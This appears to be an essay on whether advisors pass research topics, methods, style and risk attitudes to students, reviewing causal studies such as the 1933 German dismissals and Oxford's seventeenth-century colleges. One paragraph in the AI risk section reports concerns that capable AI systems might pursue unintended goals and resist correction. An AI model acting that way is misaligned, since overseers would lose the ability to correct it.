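# How research taste and attitudes to risk pass from advisors to students, and what this explains about AI

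## What is an academic lineage, and what might pass down it?

An academic lineage is a chain of researchers in which each trained the next. The vocabulary comes from family trees. The American Astronomical Society writes on its genealogy project's page that in academic genealogy "one's parent is one's thesis advisor". Two researchers with the same advisor are academic siblings.

In *The Nobel Family*, Tol (2023) traced the academic ancestry of all 727 winners of the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics. He found that 696 of them belong to a single tree, which reaches back 33 generations to Erasmus.

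The tree alone cannot show that something valuable passes from teacher to student, though perhaps it does. Tol had no comparison group of scientists who won nothing, and early modern Europe had so few professors that any one of them whose line survives may well be an academic ancestor of a large share of today's scientists. *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) has the same problem. It traces the teachers of the 64 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and finds that 54 of the 64 lineages converge on the same five Islamic and Byzantine scholars of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. An earlier version called this very unlikely to happen by chance, but the researchers have since withdrawn that claim because they had no model of what chance would produce in such a graph. Remote shared ancestry is therefore weak evidence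 that anything was passed down, and the links worth studying are mostly the near ones, between people who worked together for years.

### The doctorate and the postdoc

In most sciences, researchers now train in two stages. The first is the doctorate, which ends in a dissertation, a long piece of original research that the student writes under supervision and defends before examiners. Many graduates then take a postdoctoral position, or postdoc. Ruiz Bravo and Olsen (2007), writing for the two main public funders of American science, defined this as a "temporary and defined period of mentored advanced training". The advisor is the researcher who supervises either stage.

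*Rethinking How We Discuss the Guidance of Student Researchers in Computing* (Wilson, 2025) separates six roles that a single professor often fills at once. An advisor, in Wilson's narrow sense, steers the student towards a finished thesis. A manager hires the student and assigns tasks, a collaborator shares the research, a coach builds skills, a sponsor makes introductions, and a mentor teaches the norms of the profession, including its ethics. A student typically has one or two advisors on record with the university but may have several mentors, or none. A line in an academic family tree doesn't show who filled which role, and a student could easily pick up techniques from one person and a sense of professional duty from another.

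The arrangement is also more recent than it may seem. Chuma and colleagues describe the supervised research dissertation as a nineteenth-century German invention, tied to the reform of the Prussian universities. Clark (1992), in *On the Ironic Specimen of the Doctor of Philosophy*, recounts that the older faculties of theology, law and medicine long opposed the new degree. Saxony refused to recognise it, and Austria made it depend on a good dossier and a civil service examination. Prussia asked each candidate for a "work of research" that showed originality and personality, which is the version a modern doctoral student would recognise.

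British universities did not offer doctorates in science in the 1840s. Two British schoolteachers who wanted one, John Tyndall and Edward Frankland, had to go to the German town of Marburg in 1848, though Tyndall spoke almost no German. Melinda Baldwin tells their story in *What was it like to get a PhD in the 1840s?* (Physics Today, 2016). Many prominent British researchers had no degree at all and had learned science through apprenticeships or on their own.

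Links from before about 1800 therefore mean something different. A medieval doctorate was a licence to teach, which the candidate earned by public disputation. At universities modelled on Bologna, students in effect employed the master. In the Islamic world, a named teacher licensed a named student to transmit a particular text. For this reason, Chuma and colleagues do not treat a chain of twenty links as twenty instances of the same relation.

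### The records and what they miss

The Mathematics Genealogy Project, which the mathematician Harry Coonce founded in the 1990s, held 321,553 records in March 2025. It defines mathematics broadly enough to include computer science. For each person, it aims to list a name, a university, a year, a dissertation title and the advisor or advisors. The data come from universities, published lists of dissertations and, in large part, visitors to the site. The organisers concede in their *Mission Statement* that their model "may well be anachronistic for the earlier periods". According to the project's *News* page, the database could not properly hold more than two advisors for one person until June 2009.

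The Academic Family Tree covers all disciplines and, by its own count, includes about 835,200 people and 801,900 connections. It began as Neurotree, a genealogy of neuroscience. In *Tracing neuroscience's family tree to track its growth* (2025), David recalls that Neurotree originated in a lab meeting when he was a student. The site works like a wiki, with volunteers adding themselves, their teachers and their students to a base of records from ProQuest, a commercial database of dissertations. Volunteers have extended the tree far back in history, but some of the lines are mythical. Tol came across one that connects the medieval philosopher William of Ockham to Jesus Christ.

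The most serious gap in these records is postdocs. *A dataset of mentorship in science with semantic and demographic estimations* (Ke, Liang and colleagues, 2021) counts 743,176 training ties in a cleaned copy of the Academic Family Tree. Of these, 630,439 join a graduate student to an advisor and only 68,652 join a postdoc to one. The postdoc ties cover all countries and years, yet there are fewer of them than there were postdocs working in the United States in 2024 alone. That number was 69,877, according to *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*, a report from NCSES, the US government's statistical office for science. The Mathematics Genealogy Project does not set out to record postdoctoral ties. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known figures in modern AI, took his doctorate in Paris and then was a postdoc with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, so a tree of doctorates leaves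 out his tie to Hinton.

Coverage also varies by field. In the data that Ke and colleagues cleaned, 16.7 per cent of the researchers are neuroscientists and 2.8 per cent are computer scientists. Because volunteers supply much of the information, famous people and their students are more likely to appear than obscure ones, which makes it harder to tell whether famous advisors produce famous students.

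ProQuest lists co-advisors, but researchers often drop them. For example, *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) covers 31,840 university teachers and uses only the first advisor wherever ProQuest names several. French records are better because universities file them as part of the formal examination of a thesis. *Doctoral Theses in France (1985-2025)* (Aboucaya and Jasim, 2026) presents a dataset of about 479,000 theses, with room for six supervisors each. The average number of supervisors per thesis rises over the four decades, partly because record-keeping improved but also because joint supervision became more common. A tree with one parent per student therefore fits recent science worse than it fits older science.

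Official records also leave out some mentors and peers. One astronomer, in *Academic Genealogy*, redrew a personal tree by hand to add mentors that an automated version had missed, and found that even the fuller tree included no peers. Tol similarly notes that the advisor named in official records may not have been the actual teacher.

Trees also run in one direction, from teacher to student. They leave out upward influence, the changes a student brings about in an advisor, even when everyone involved remembers them. When Chuma and colleagues assembled their graph, they found 369 pairs in which each person appeared as the other's teacher, and they deleted these links because a loop makes it impossible to trace ancestry backwards. Some of the pairs were probably errors, but others may have been colleagues who taught each other.

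### Problems, methods, taste and values

The most visible thing an advisor can pass on is a research problem. Frankland, one of the founders of organometallic chemistry, the study of compounds that join carbon to a metal, first took up the subject at Marburg while working with the chemist Robert Bunsen. Bunsen had worked on similar compounds of arsenic. But Frankland was already a practising chemist and had chosen Marburg in order to work with Bunsen. The resemblance between their work could therefore come from influence, a change in the student that the advisor causes, or from selection, in which people who are already alike choose each other. Telling the two apart is the central difficulty in studying what advisors pass on.

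Researchers usually measure this inheritance by topic overlap, which is how closely a student's later subjects match the advisor's, judged from keywords or the text of papers. Ke and colleagues compared texts and found that 97.4 per cent of doctoral students were closer in topic to their own advisor than to a randomly chosen scientist. This is a weak test, because the random scientist might work in an unrelated field.

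People can pass on a method without passing on the problems they used it for. Users of the calculus, for example, took it from geometry into mechanics, astronomy and much else. Newton and Leibniz both had the calculus, but in the record that Chuma and colleagues traced, 47 of the 64 Fields Medal lineages pass through Leibniz, by way of Johann Bernoulli and Leonhard Euler, and only four pass through Newton, who trained few successors. Even the link from Leibniz to the Bernoullis was partly a matter of reading, because they learned the calculus largely from his papers and letters.

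Other methods are harder to write down. Frankland often spent a day or more washing, distilling and drying his chemicals before he could use them. Knowing when a compound is clean enough to trust is typical tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by working beside someone and that written instructions do not fully convey.

Research taste is judgement about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. Tyndall's career depended on such a judgement. He wrote his dissertation on the geometry of screw surfaces because he knew mathematics best and his savings were running out. But he was absorbed by a side project with his physics professor, Hermann Knoblauch, on how crystals behave near a magnet. He pursued it, and it earned him election to the Royal Society in 1852. Knoblauch may have taught him to see that the crystals were more promising, or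 Tyndall may have seen it himself. A genealogy would record his dissertation title, which gives no sign of the physics or of Knoblauch.

The last candidate is values, meaning convictions about what a researcher owes to the truth, to colleagues and to the public. A student who watches an advisor withdraw a flattering result after finding a mistake in it learns something about honesty that courses don't teach. But values can also be lost over the generations. The nearest common ancestor of 668 of Tol's Nobel laureates is Emmanuel Stupanus, a seventeenth-century professor at Basel. He is best known for opposing the use of empirical evidence in medicine, and Tol remarks that Stupanus would be aghast at most of his descendants.

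### Two attitudes to risk

"Attitude to risk" can mean two things. One is research risk appetite, the willingness to work on projects that are likely to fail but would matter if they succeeded. The researcher bears most of the loss from failure, in wasted years and perhaps a stalled career. The other is concern about the harm a technology might do. That harm falls on other people, and it may be largest when the research succeeds.

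Modern AI offers an example of how much the two can differ, but it needs some background. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers set these strengths through training rather than by hand. They show the network a very large number of examples and, after each batch, adjust the strengths slightly to reduce its errors. Deep learning, which underlies today's chatbots and image generators, uses networks with many layers of these units.

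For much of the 1990s and 2000s, most AI researchers thought neural networks were unpromising. LeCun and Hinton worked on them anyway, which shows a large appetite for research risk. But LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence, while Hinton now warns of catastrophe. In other fields, it is fairly common for people to worry about disaster but avoid risky research. For example, an engineer who dreads a meltdown might spend thirty years making small, dependable improvements to reactor valves.

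Hinton and others worry mainly that AI systems more capable than people will pursue goals their makers never intended and resist correction, and that people will lose control over the future or die in enormous numbers as a result. This fear comes partly from how neural networks are made. Training sets the connection strengths, so developers cannot simply read off from them what a system will do in a new situation. Many also worry about deliberate misuse, for instance to build biological weapons or seize power. Concern about AI risk, in the full sense, is the belief that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that researchers should act on this. Some researchers accept that a catastrophe is possible but think it is too early to do anything useful about it.

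## How can an advisor's influence be told apart from a student's choice of advisor?

Doctoral students still often choose an advisor whose work they admire, as Frankland chose Bunsen, and advisors accept applicants whose interests suit the group. Students would therefore resemble their advisors to some degree even if the advisors taught them nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 students enter a department that has a bold advisor and a cautious one. A hundred of the students are bold, meaning they have a large research risk appetite, and a hundred are cautious. Eighty of each kind choose the like-minded advisor, and the other 20 of each kind choose the opposite one, perhaps because they prefer the topic. The bold advisor's group is now 80 per cent bold and the cautious advisor's group is 20 per cent bold. Neither advisor has changed anyone, but an observer who first met the students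 at graduation would see a gap of 60 percentage points and might well attribute it to the advisors' influence.

Now suppose each advisor converts a tenth of the students whose attitude to risk differs from their own. Two of the bold advisor's 20 cautious students become bold, and two of the cautious advisor's 20 bold students become cautious. Now 82 per cent of the bold advisor's students are bold, compared with 18 per cent of the cautious advisor's. But an observer would see the same figures if the advisors had no influence and 82 students of each kind, rather than 80, had chosen a like-minded advisor.

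In general, if a share s of students choose a like-minded advisor and each advisor converts a share c of the unlike ones, the bold advisor's group ends up with a bold share of s + c(1 − s). The observer has one number and two unknowns. All of these combinations give 82 and 18 per cent:

| Students who choose a like-minded advisor | Unlike students whom each advisor converts |
|---|---|
| 82% | 0% |
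| 80% | 10% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 50% | 64% |

In the bottom row, students pick advisors at random, and the advisors convert nearly two-thirds of the students who differ from them. So the same resemblance between students and advisors is compatible with no influence or a great deal of it. A stronger resemblance doesn't help much either, unless we know how the students chose their advisors.

Selection can also continue after students arrive. If half of the students who differ from their advisor in the original example leave before finishing, the bold advisor graduates 80 bold students and 10 cautious ones, so 89 per cent of the graduates are bold. Academic family trees consist mostly of people who finished, so these departures would not show up in them.

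The most obvious way to tell them apart is to find out what students were like before they met the advisor. For a single famous pair, this may be the only way, and the evidence has to come from dated letters, early papers and the recollections of people who knew the student at the time. Dates also help to show when a student influenced an advisor, since an advisor who came to a view after the student did can hardly have been its source. However, a student who changed during the doctorate might have changed anyway, and one who arrived already agreeing with the advisor may have picked up the view from the advisor's papers.

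### Shared surroundings

A third explanation for resemblance, besides influence and selection, is a shared environment. An advisor and a student usually work in the same department, in the same decade, with money from the same funders. If a foundation starts to offer ten-year grants, both can take on riskier projects. If the grants stop, both may turn to safer work without either having learned caution from the other.

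*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) gives the example of a better laboratory, which helps professors publish more and also helps their students. The professors' output and the students' success would then rise together even if the professors' teaching had no effect.

Waldinger also points to measurement error. Citation counts are only a rough measure of what makes a professor valuable to a student, and such noise normally makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. A simple correlation can therefore be too high or too low, although selection probably pushes it upwards in most cases.

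### Four research designs

Matching can reduce the problem. A researcher pairs each bold advisor with a cautious one who is similar in field, department, age, funding and number of students, then compares the two advisors' students. This assumes that the groups don't differ in any other way that matters, which is often doubtful because databases rarely record the ambition that leads a student to choose a bold advisor.

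A larger sample does not separate an advisor's influence from a student's choice of advisor. *What makes a productive research student?* (Corsini, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2022) covered all 77,143 students who took doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in France between 2000 and 2014. Students published more when their supervisors were productive, in mid-career and supported by a national grant. With so many students, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the result could still arise if able students prefer supervisors with grants.

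Some researchers have found better things to match on. Waldinger describes how Dale and Krueger (2002) compared American undergraduates who had been accepted by similar sets of colleges. Admissions officers had judged these students to be comparable, presumably using information that exam scores miss. Dale and Krueger found no evidence that attending a more selective college raised earnings in general, though it did for children from disadvantaged families. Another team compared twins and found that private colleges and those with higher-paid faculty did raise earnings. The two studies measured college quality differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. The twins who chose better colleges may also have differed from their siblings beforehand.

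A second design uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects which advisor a student gets, or what the advisor is like, but has no other connection to how the student turns out. Suppose a change in a university's administrative rules moves 10 per cent of its students from cautious advisors to bold ones, and the share of students who graduate bold then rises by one percentage point. Dividing 1 per cent by 10 per cent shows that having a bold advisor raised the chance of being bold by 10 percentage points among the students who moved. This matches the one-in-ten conversion rate in the worked example, and the researcher doesn't need to know how the other students chose their advisors.

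It is hard to find a variable that changes an advisor's influence without affecting which students choose that advisor. Rose and Shekhar (2023), in *Adviser Connectedness and Placement Outcomes in the Economics Job Market*, tested whether well-connected advisors get their students better jobs. They used changes in how central the advisor's co-authors were in the research network in the year the student looked for work. Students choose advisors years earlier and could hardly have foreseen these changes. Rose and Shekhar found that better-connected advisors placed students at higher-ranked institutions. The design assumes that the co-authors' centrality affects the student's placement only through the advisor. This assumption would fail if, for instance, the whole subfield had become fashionable and employers wanted anyone who worked in it.

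Researchers can also compare a department's students before and after an advisor leaves, then subtract the change over the same period in departments that lost nobody. This removes fixed differences between departments and anything that affected all of them at once. It assumes that the two groups of departments would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption is risky for ordinary job moves, because professors may leave a department that is already in decline. Deaths and forced dismissals are usually better cases to study. Even then, a student who loses an advisor partway through a degree also loses time and a source of recommendation letters, so the estimate may include the effects of that disruption.

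Random assignment is the cleanest way to separate the two, because it makes students with different advisors alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. *Are good researchers also good teachers* uses data from the business and economics school at Maastricht University, which assigns students to course teachers at random. However, a course teacher spends much less time with a student than a doctoral advisor does. And if bold advisors also tend to have more grant money, random assignment would show the effect of having such an advisor, but not whether the boldness or the money was responsible. It might also understate the influence of advisors whom students choose for themselves, because students who chose an advisor out of admiration may be more willing to learn from that person than students who were assigned one.

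### Mathematics in Germany after 1933

On 7 April 1933, about two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. In 1933 and 1934, German universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. These 41 had produced almost half of the field's output, weighted by citations.

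The losses were very uneven. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while Hamburg and Munich lost none. David Hilbert, the most eminent mathematician at Göttingen, told the Nazi education minister that there was really no mathematics left there.

Waldinger saw that the government had changed the quality of some departments but not others, for reasons unrelated to doctoral training. He used records of 690 students who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938, including their later careers. He scored each professor by the citations to their articles published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, and used the average score in each department as its quality. A department whose professors scored 1, 2 and 3 would have a quality of 2, which would fall to 1.5 if it lost the professor who scored 3.

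Waldinger first estimated how much the dismissals had changed each department's average quality and its number of students per professor. He then estimated how students' results changed in response, comparing students within the same department over time and allowing for differences between graduating years. Some departments lost professors of below-average standing. The technical university at Aachen, for example, lost three of its seven professors, and its average quality rose. Waldinger could estimate the effects of numbers and quality separately because the two did not always fall together. According to Times Higher Education, he ruled out that the harm came merely from having fewer professors per student.

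The effects were large. The table shows Waldinger's estimates for an increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality, which is a typical difference between departments.

| Outcome for the student | Average in the sample | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
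| Received any citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

The study assumes that affected and unaffected departments were on the same trend before 1933. Waldinger tested this in several ways and found that they were. He also repeated the analysis without Jewish students, whom the regime persecuted directly, and the results held. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once, so few could have kept supervising their students informally. Replacements were slow to arrive, partly because the German states did not want to pay both a pension and a new salary for the same chair.

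Students in the sample changed university once on average, so some of the ablest may have left the damaged departments. The results would then partly reflect students' choice of department. Waldinger controlled for the father's occupation in some of his estimates, which would account for part of such a shift.

For the study of lineages, a bigger limitation is that Waldinger measured the average quality of a department. The press report is about students whose own supervisors were highly cited, but a student whose advisor kept his post still counted as affected if other professors in the department had gone. The harm could have come from losing an advisor, a lecture course, a seminar or useful contacts. The study therefore deals with selection much better than it separates the advisor's effect from that of the rest of the department. It also measures success, and students can become more successful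 without acquiring anyone's taste or attitude to risk.

In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used the same dismissals to study the professors who stayed. The quality of their co-authors affected their productivity, but the quality of their local colleagues did not. He suggests that local colleagues matter more to young researchers because they do not yet have a professional network elsewhere. If so, the people nearby may have unusual influence during the doctoral years.

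### Star advisors in economics

Angrist and Diederichs (2024), in *Dissertation Paths*, came closer to measuring individual advisors. They studied 5,676 people who earned economics-related doctorates between 1994 and 2017 at eight elite American universities: Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Northwestern, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. They counted the papers each graduate published in 137 highly cited journals in the six years after the degree. Graduates averaged 1.56 papers in these journals, and about half had none.

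Angrist and Diederichs began with student-level comparisons, which most research on advisors relies on. Graduates did better if their advisors had published more in the previous five years or if the advisors' earlier students had been successful. When advisor traits were considered one at a time, the record of past students was the best predictor. One additional paper per past student was associated with 0.43 more papers for the current one. Writing a paper with an advisor before graduating made no difference. Even with all these factors included, the models explained no more than 14 per cent of the variation in graduates' output.

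This pattern could easily come from selection. Advisors with successful former students attract applicants and may give their places to the most promising ones. In *Fast Track or Failure*, an earlier study of Dutch doctoral students in economics, Van Ours and Ridder reported that students with productive supervisors were more likely to finish, apparently because these supervisors attracted and selected better students.

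Angrist and Diederichs therefore compared whole schools over time. Sorting within a department cannot change its total number of bold graduates, so a change in the total suggests influence. Suppose the cautious advisor in the worked example retires and a second bold advisor takes over the post. If advisors have no influence, the department will still produce 100 bold graduates, however students choose between the two advisors. If each advisor converts a tenth of the students whose attitude to risk differs from their own, ten of the 100 cautious students will turn bold and the total will be 110.

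In the same way, they asked whether a school's graduates published more, on average, in years when its advisors had stronger records. They allowed for lasting differences between schools and for trends common to all schools. The table compares the two kinds of estimate, in additional papers per graduate. The ranges show the 95 per cent margin of error.

| Difference in the student's advisors | Student-level estimate | School-level estimate |
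|---|---|---|
| One more paper of their own | 0.09 | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.25) |
| One more past student each | 0.00 | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| One more paper per past student | 0.28 | 0.05 (−0.34 to 0.44) |

The apparent effect of an advisor's own research does not shrink, and the estimate is higher at school level. The apparent effect of having trained successful students falls by more than four-fifths, but this result is uncertain because the range includes both zero and the original 0.28. Angrist and Diederichs reasonably conclude that the evidence for a causal effect is weak, but they have not shown that there is no effect.

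Their method also leaves some selection in place, because it removes sorting among the advisors at one school but not sorting between schools. If a famous new advisor draws better applicants to Princeton, the Princeton average will rise even if the advisor has no influence on students. A university that gets more money might hire stars and offer larger stipends in the same year, with similar results. Both problems would tend to inflate the school-level estimates, including the one for advisors' own research.

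These findings agree with Waldinger's on the main point, that students did better when the researchers around them were better at research. Angrist and Diederichs could not confirm that some advisors have a separate gift for producing successful students, which is closer to what people usually mean by a great mentor. Waldinger's large effects also came from a larger shock. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians in two years, whereas an elite economics department that loses one star still has many others, and its students have three advisors each on average.

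Angrist and Diederichs also followed star advisors who changed universities. When advisors with an outstanding record of successful students moved, there was little sign that graduates of the new school went on to publish more. But when professors with very large numbers of students moved, the number of dissertations citing their work clearly fell at the old school and rose at the new one. Some applicants may have followed these professors because they already shared their interests. Still, the contrast suggests that an advisor can more easily change what students work on than how successful they become.

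## Do students take over their advisors' problems and methods?

The best causal evidence that teachers change what their students work on comes from the seventeenth century. Koschnick (2023), in *On the Shoulders of Science*, studied Oxford and Cambridge during the Scientific Revolution, when experiment and mathematics displaced much of what universities had taught about nature since the Middle Ages. He used data on 111,242 students, some of whom later became teachers, to ask whether students whose teachers wrote about the new sciences went on to write about them too.

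Historians have long disagreed about how much of the new science college teachers taught. The official curriculum stayed close to Aristotle, and one biographer of Newton described Cambridge as "fast approaching the status of an intellectual wasteland". But other historians have collected cases of teachers who taught the new science. By Koschnick's count, 10 to 15 per cent of college teachers in a typical year had published on a scientific subject at least once.

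Students at these universities belonged to a college, where resident academics called fellows taught them, ate with them and sometimes shared a bedroom with them. Because students had no doctoral advisors, Koschnick links each of them to all the fellows at his college in the year the student arrived.

### Measuring direction of research

The titles of seventeenth-century books on scientific subjects averaged 48 words and worked rather like the abstract of a modern paper. Koschnick took about 470,000 titles published in Britain and North America between 1600 and 1800. Librarians had already assigned subjects to roughly 30 per cent, so he trained a language model, a neural network that processes text, to reproduce their choices and then used it to classify the rest. Of the 47 subjects, he counts nine as part of the Scientific Revolution: astronomy, almanacs, applied physics, mathematics, chemistry,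 biology, geography, medicine and scientific instruments.

A person's direction of research is the share of their publications in each subject. Someone who published ten works, two on astronomy and one on medicine, scores 0.2 for astronomy, 0.1 for medicine and zero for the other seven sciences. Koschnick scores the fellows of each college the same way.

He then compares subjects within each student's own output. If the fellows of one college write a lot about astronomy and nothing about chemistry, and they influence their students, those students should favour astronomy over chemistry more than students elsewhere do. Comparing subjects for the same person rules out general ability, wealth and schooling as explanations, but not an interest in astronomy that the student had before arriving.

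The method only works for people who published something, which reduces the sample to 1,276 students at Oxford and 1,359 at Cambridge. Among them, Koschnick reports that doubling the fellows' share of publications in a science raised the students' lifetime share in that science by 3 per cent at Oxford and 1 per cent at Cambridge. (He extrapolates from small changes. The exact figure for a doubling at Oxford is nearer 2 per cent.)

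These are percentages of a small number. The nine sciences made up 4.53 per cent of everything Oxford graduates published, so a 3 per cent increase would have raised their share to about 4.67 per cent. But few fellows wrote on any given science, so a doubling often meant very little extra teaching. Koschnick also considers an increase of one standard deviation, which would have multiplied the average share of the fellows' work in a science more than sevenfold. He calculates that this would have raised the students' share by 13 per cent at Oxford, although his main estimate implies only about 6 per cent.

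Another reason for caution about the exact percentages is that Koschnick adds a small number to every share before taking its logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Most students published nothing in most sciences, and most had no teacher who did, so the size of the estimated effect depends partly on the number he added and is less trustworthy than its direction.

### Three ways to deal with students' choice of college

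A boy who already loved astronomy might have picked a college known for it. Koschnick first addressed this by using the student's home region as an instrumental variable, since a student's interests cannot affect where he was born. Region influenced the choice of college because many founders had reserved scholarships for boys from their own part of the country, and parents liked colleges where they had local connections. Koschnick picked out the hundreds (old administrative districts smaller than a county) that sent more than a fifth of their Oxford students to a single college. He then assigned each student from such a district the fellows of that college, whether or not the student went there.

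This left 527 published students, all from Oxford. Doubling the fellows' share raised the students' share by 3.6 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent when Koschnick used the colleges the same students actually attended. The margin of error is wide, from about 1 to 6 per cent, but the two figures are close, which suggests that choice of college explains little of the resemblance.

This fits what is known of parents' opinions. Some regarded mathematics as a black art. In 1688 one father told his son he was glad the son had given up a chemistry course, because chemistry often impoverished those who studied it and brought "constantly a trayne of beggars along with it". Such parents are unlikely to have chosen a college for its scientists. A student's home region could still have shaped his interests in some other way, for instance if it had many instrument makers. Koschnick looked for faster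 town growth in regions linked to scientific colleges and found no sign of it.

The second design uses an upheaval similar to the German dismissals of 1933. Oxford had sided with the king in the English Civil War. After Parliament won, it sent a board of "visitors" to the university, and they expelled about half of the fellows for refusing to submit. Between 1648 and 1652 the colleges received 395 new fellows, 301 of them chosen by the visitors. Koschnick focuses on the 286 of these who came from outside the college they joined. He argues that the visitors, who were mostly politicians, knew little about each college's intellectual habits and wanted to break with them anyway. The scientifically minded newcomers were therefore assigned to colleges almost at random.

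The estimated effect here is much larger. Doubling the new fellows' share of work in a science raised their students' share by 15 per cent, or 13 per cent according to the chapter's opening summary. But the effect appears clearly only among students who arrived between 1655 and 1659, and Koschnick found nothing similar for the fellows whom the colleges later chose. The visitors' appointees were younger than the fellows who had survived the purge, which may have brought them closer to their students. They also taught at a time when Puritan reformers were keen on the new science.

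| Comparison | Published students | Rise in students' share if teachers' share doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, actual college | 1,359 | 1% |
| Oxford, actual college | 1,276 | 3% |
| Oxford, college predicted from home region | 527 | 3.6% |
| Oxford, fellows appointed by the visitors | 526 | 13–15% |

Koschnick's 2025 working paper, *Teacher-directed scientific change*, adds a third design. Fellows kept their posts for only about ten years on average, so colleges regularly lost teachers. Koschnick compares students before and after these departures, so the design doesn't depend on one political crisis or on regional scholarships. He again concludes that teachers shaped what their students worked on. As with any ordinary job move, though, a fellow may have left because the college was already losing interest in his subject.

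The designs have different faults, so self-selection is unlikely to account for all of their results. Their estimates of the size of the effect are much less consistent. I would trust the figure of around 3 per cent more than the one from the visitors' appointments, which rests on a few unusual years.

### What the fellows passed on

The fellows seem to have changed their students' subjects without making them more productive. Students with scientifically active teachers were no more likely to publish, and at Cambridge they may have published slightly less. This resembles the pattern among star economists who changed universities.

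Koschnick also examined how original the fellows were and how close their work was to the papers in the Royal Society's journal, then Britain's only scientific journal. At Oxford, each of these traits on its own predicted what students would write about, though less strongly than the fellows' choice of subjects did. When he put all the measures into one model, none was statistically significant, because the same fellows tended to score well on all of them. Koschnick thinks the choice of subjects mattered most, and he may be right, but his data aren't enough to tell.

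Koschnick ran the same analysis on other kinds of writing. Religious subjects passed from teacher to student about as strongly as the sciences did, with an estimate of 4.1 per cent at Cambridge and a statistically insignificant 1.6 per cent at Oxford. He found no clear effect for classical learning, public affairs or the arts. He suggests that teachers have more influence over subjects that are in dispute, as religion and the new science were then. That would matter a great deal for any study of how unpopular ideas survive. The suggestion is plausible but not yet well supported, because the estimates for the arts are larger than some of those for science and are just too uncertain to show a clear effect.

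These figures describe the average influence of a whole college, so they may understate what one close teacher can do. They also exclude teachers who held no fellowship. Robert Boyle, one of the leading experimenters of the century, lodged in Oxford outside the colleges. Robert Hooke, then a student, worked there as his laboratory assistant and became a major scientist. Koschnick's method would attribute any influence on Hooke to the fellows of Hooke's college.

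### Writing style and academic siblings

*Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy* (Manzo, 2026) tested whether advisors and their students write alike. Manzo used the Mathematics Genealogy Project to identify 2,501 advisor-student pairs and 14,398 pairs of academic siblings, who are students of the same advisor. Everyone in the sample had posted at least two sole-author papers online before 2024, when AI-written prose was less of a problem. Manzo used only the abstracts of these sole-author papers, so no advisor had co-written the text.

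Manzo fed the abstracts to a neural network trained to recognise authors. It converts each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and texts by the same person tend to produce similar lists. He averaged the lists for each author and measured the distance between authors. Advisors and students were 39.9 per cent closer than random pairs from the same field. Students who shared an advisor were 34.2 per cent closer if they had trained at the same university, and 30.4 per cent closer if they had trained at different ones because the advisor had moved. People who shared only their doctoral university were just 3.2 per cent closer, which suggests that the department isn't the source of the resemblance.

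Manzo repeated the work with two other networks. One of them, StyleDistance, is meant to ignore subject matter and respond only to style. The table compares its results with those of the main network. On the scale used, 0 per cent means as different as two strangers in the same field, and 100 per cent means as similar as two halves of one person's work.

| Relationship | Main network | Network meant to ignore subject |
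|---|---|---|
| Advisor and student | 62% | 63% |
| Siblings, same university | 54% | 35% |
| Siblings, different universities | 47% | 24% |
| Same university only | 5% | −3% |

The two networks give similar results for advisors and students, but siblings look much less alike in the one that gives less weight to subject matter. Some of the similarity the main network detects between siblings is therefore probably due to shared topics. Abstracts mostly describe problems, and comparing people within the same field is a loose control when the field is as broad as mathematics. Two students of a number theorist will share technical words that a random pair of mathematicians won't. But topics don't explain all of the similarity, since the 473 advisor-student pairs who published in different fields were still 26.7 per cent closer than chance.

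Language background also matters. Unrelated authors who share a surname, and so often a native language, were 18.1 per cent closer than random pairs. Advisors sometimes recruit students from their own country, so Manzo could not separate the effect of language background from the effect of training.

The similarity is strong enough to mislead software that tries to identify authors. When Manzo used the main network to identify who had written a paper, it was wrong in 1,559 of 2,881 cases. In 8 per cent of these errors, it named the true author's advisor, student, academic sibling or a graduate of the same university, 11 times as often as expected by chance.

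Manzo's study has no equivalent of Koschnick's expulsions, though. He argues that a shared advisor best explains why siblings who may never have met write alike. But siblings also chose the same advisor, and people who already like short, abstract proofs may seek out an advisor who writes them. The study is good evidence that siblings resemble each other, but weaker evidence that the advisor caused the resemblance.

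### How Feynman diagrams spread

Research subjects and phrases can be traced in print, but for methods the most detailed evidence is historical. The best case is the Feynman diagram, which physicists adopted after the Second World War. In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005), David Kaiser traced how they learned to use it.

The tool solved a bookkeeping problem. In the quantum theory of electricity and light, two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, or particles of light. They can exchange any number of photons, and a physicist has to add up all the possibilities. Each extra photon makes the contribution about 137 times smaller, so considering only a few photons should be enough. But even the first round of corrections could run to hundreds of terms, some several lines long, and it was easy to lose one. Many of the terms also came out infinite.

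Richard Feynman proposed drawing each possibility. A straight line stands for an electron, a wavy line stands for a photon, and a corner where they meet stands for an electron emitting or absorbing a photon. There is one way to draw the exchange of a single photon, and there are nine ways to draw the exchange of two. The physicist draws every distinct picture, replaces each line and corner with a fixed mathematical expression, and adds up the results. The physicist can then remove the infinities one expression at a time.

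Feynman presented this to 28 leading theorists at a private meeting in Pennsylvania in the spring of 1948, and hardly anyone understood him. Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac, two founders of quantum physics, kept interrupting. Even Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell and an expert on the theory, needed repeated coaching afterwards.

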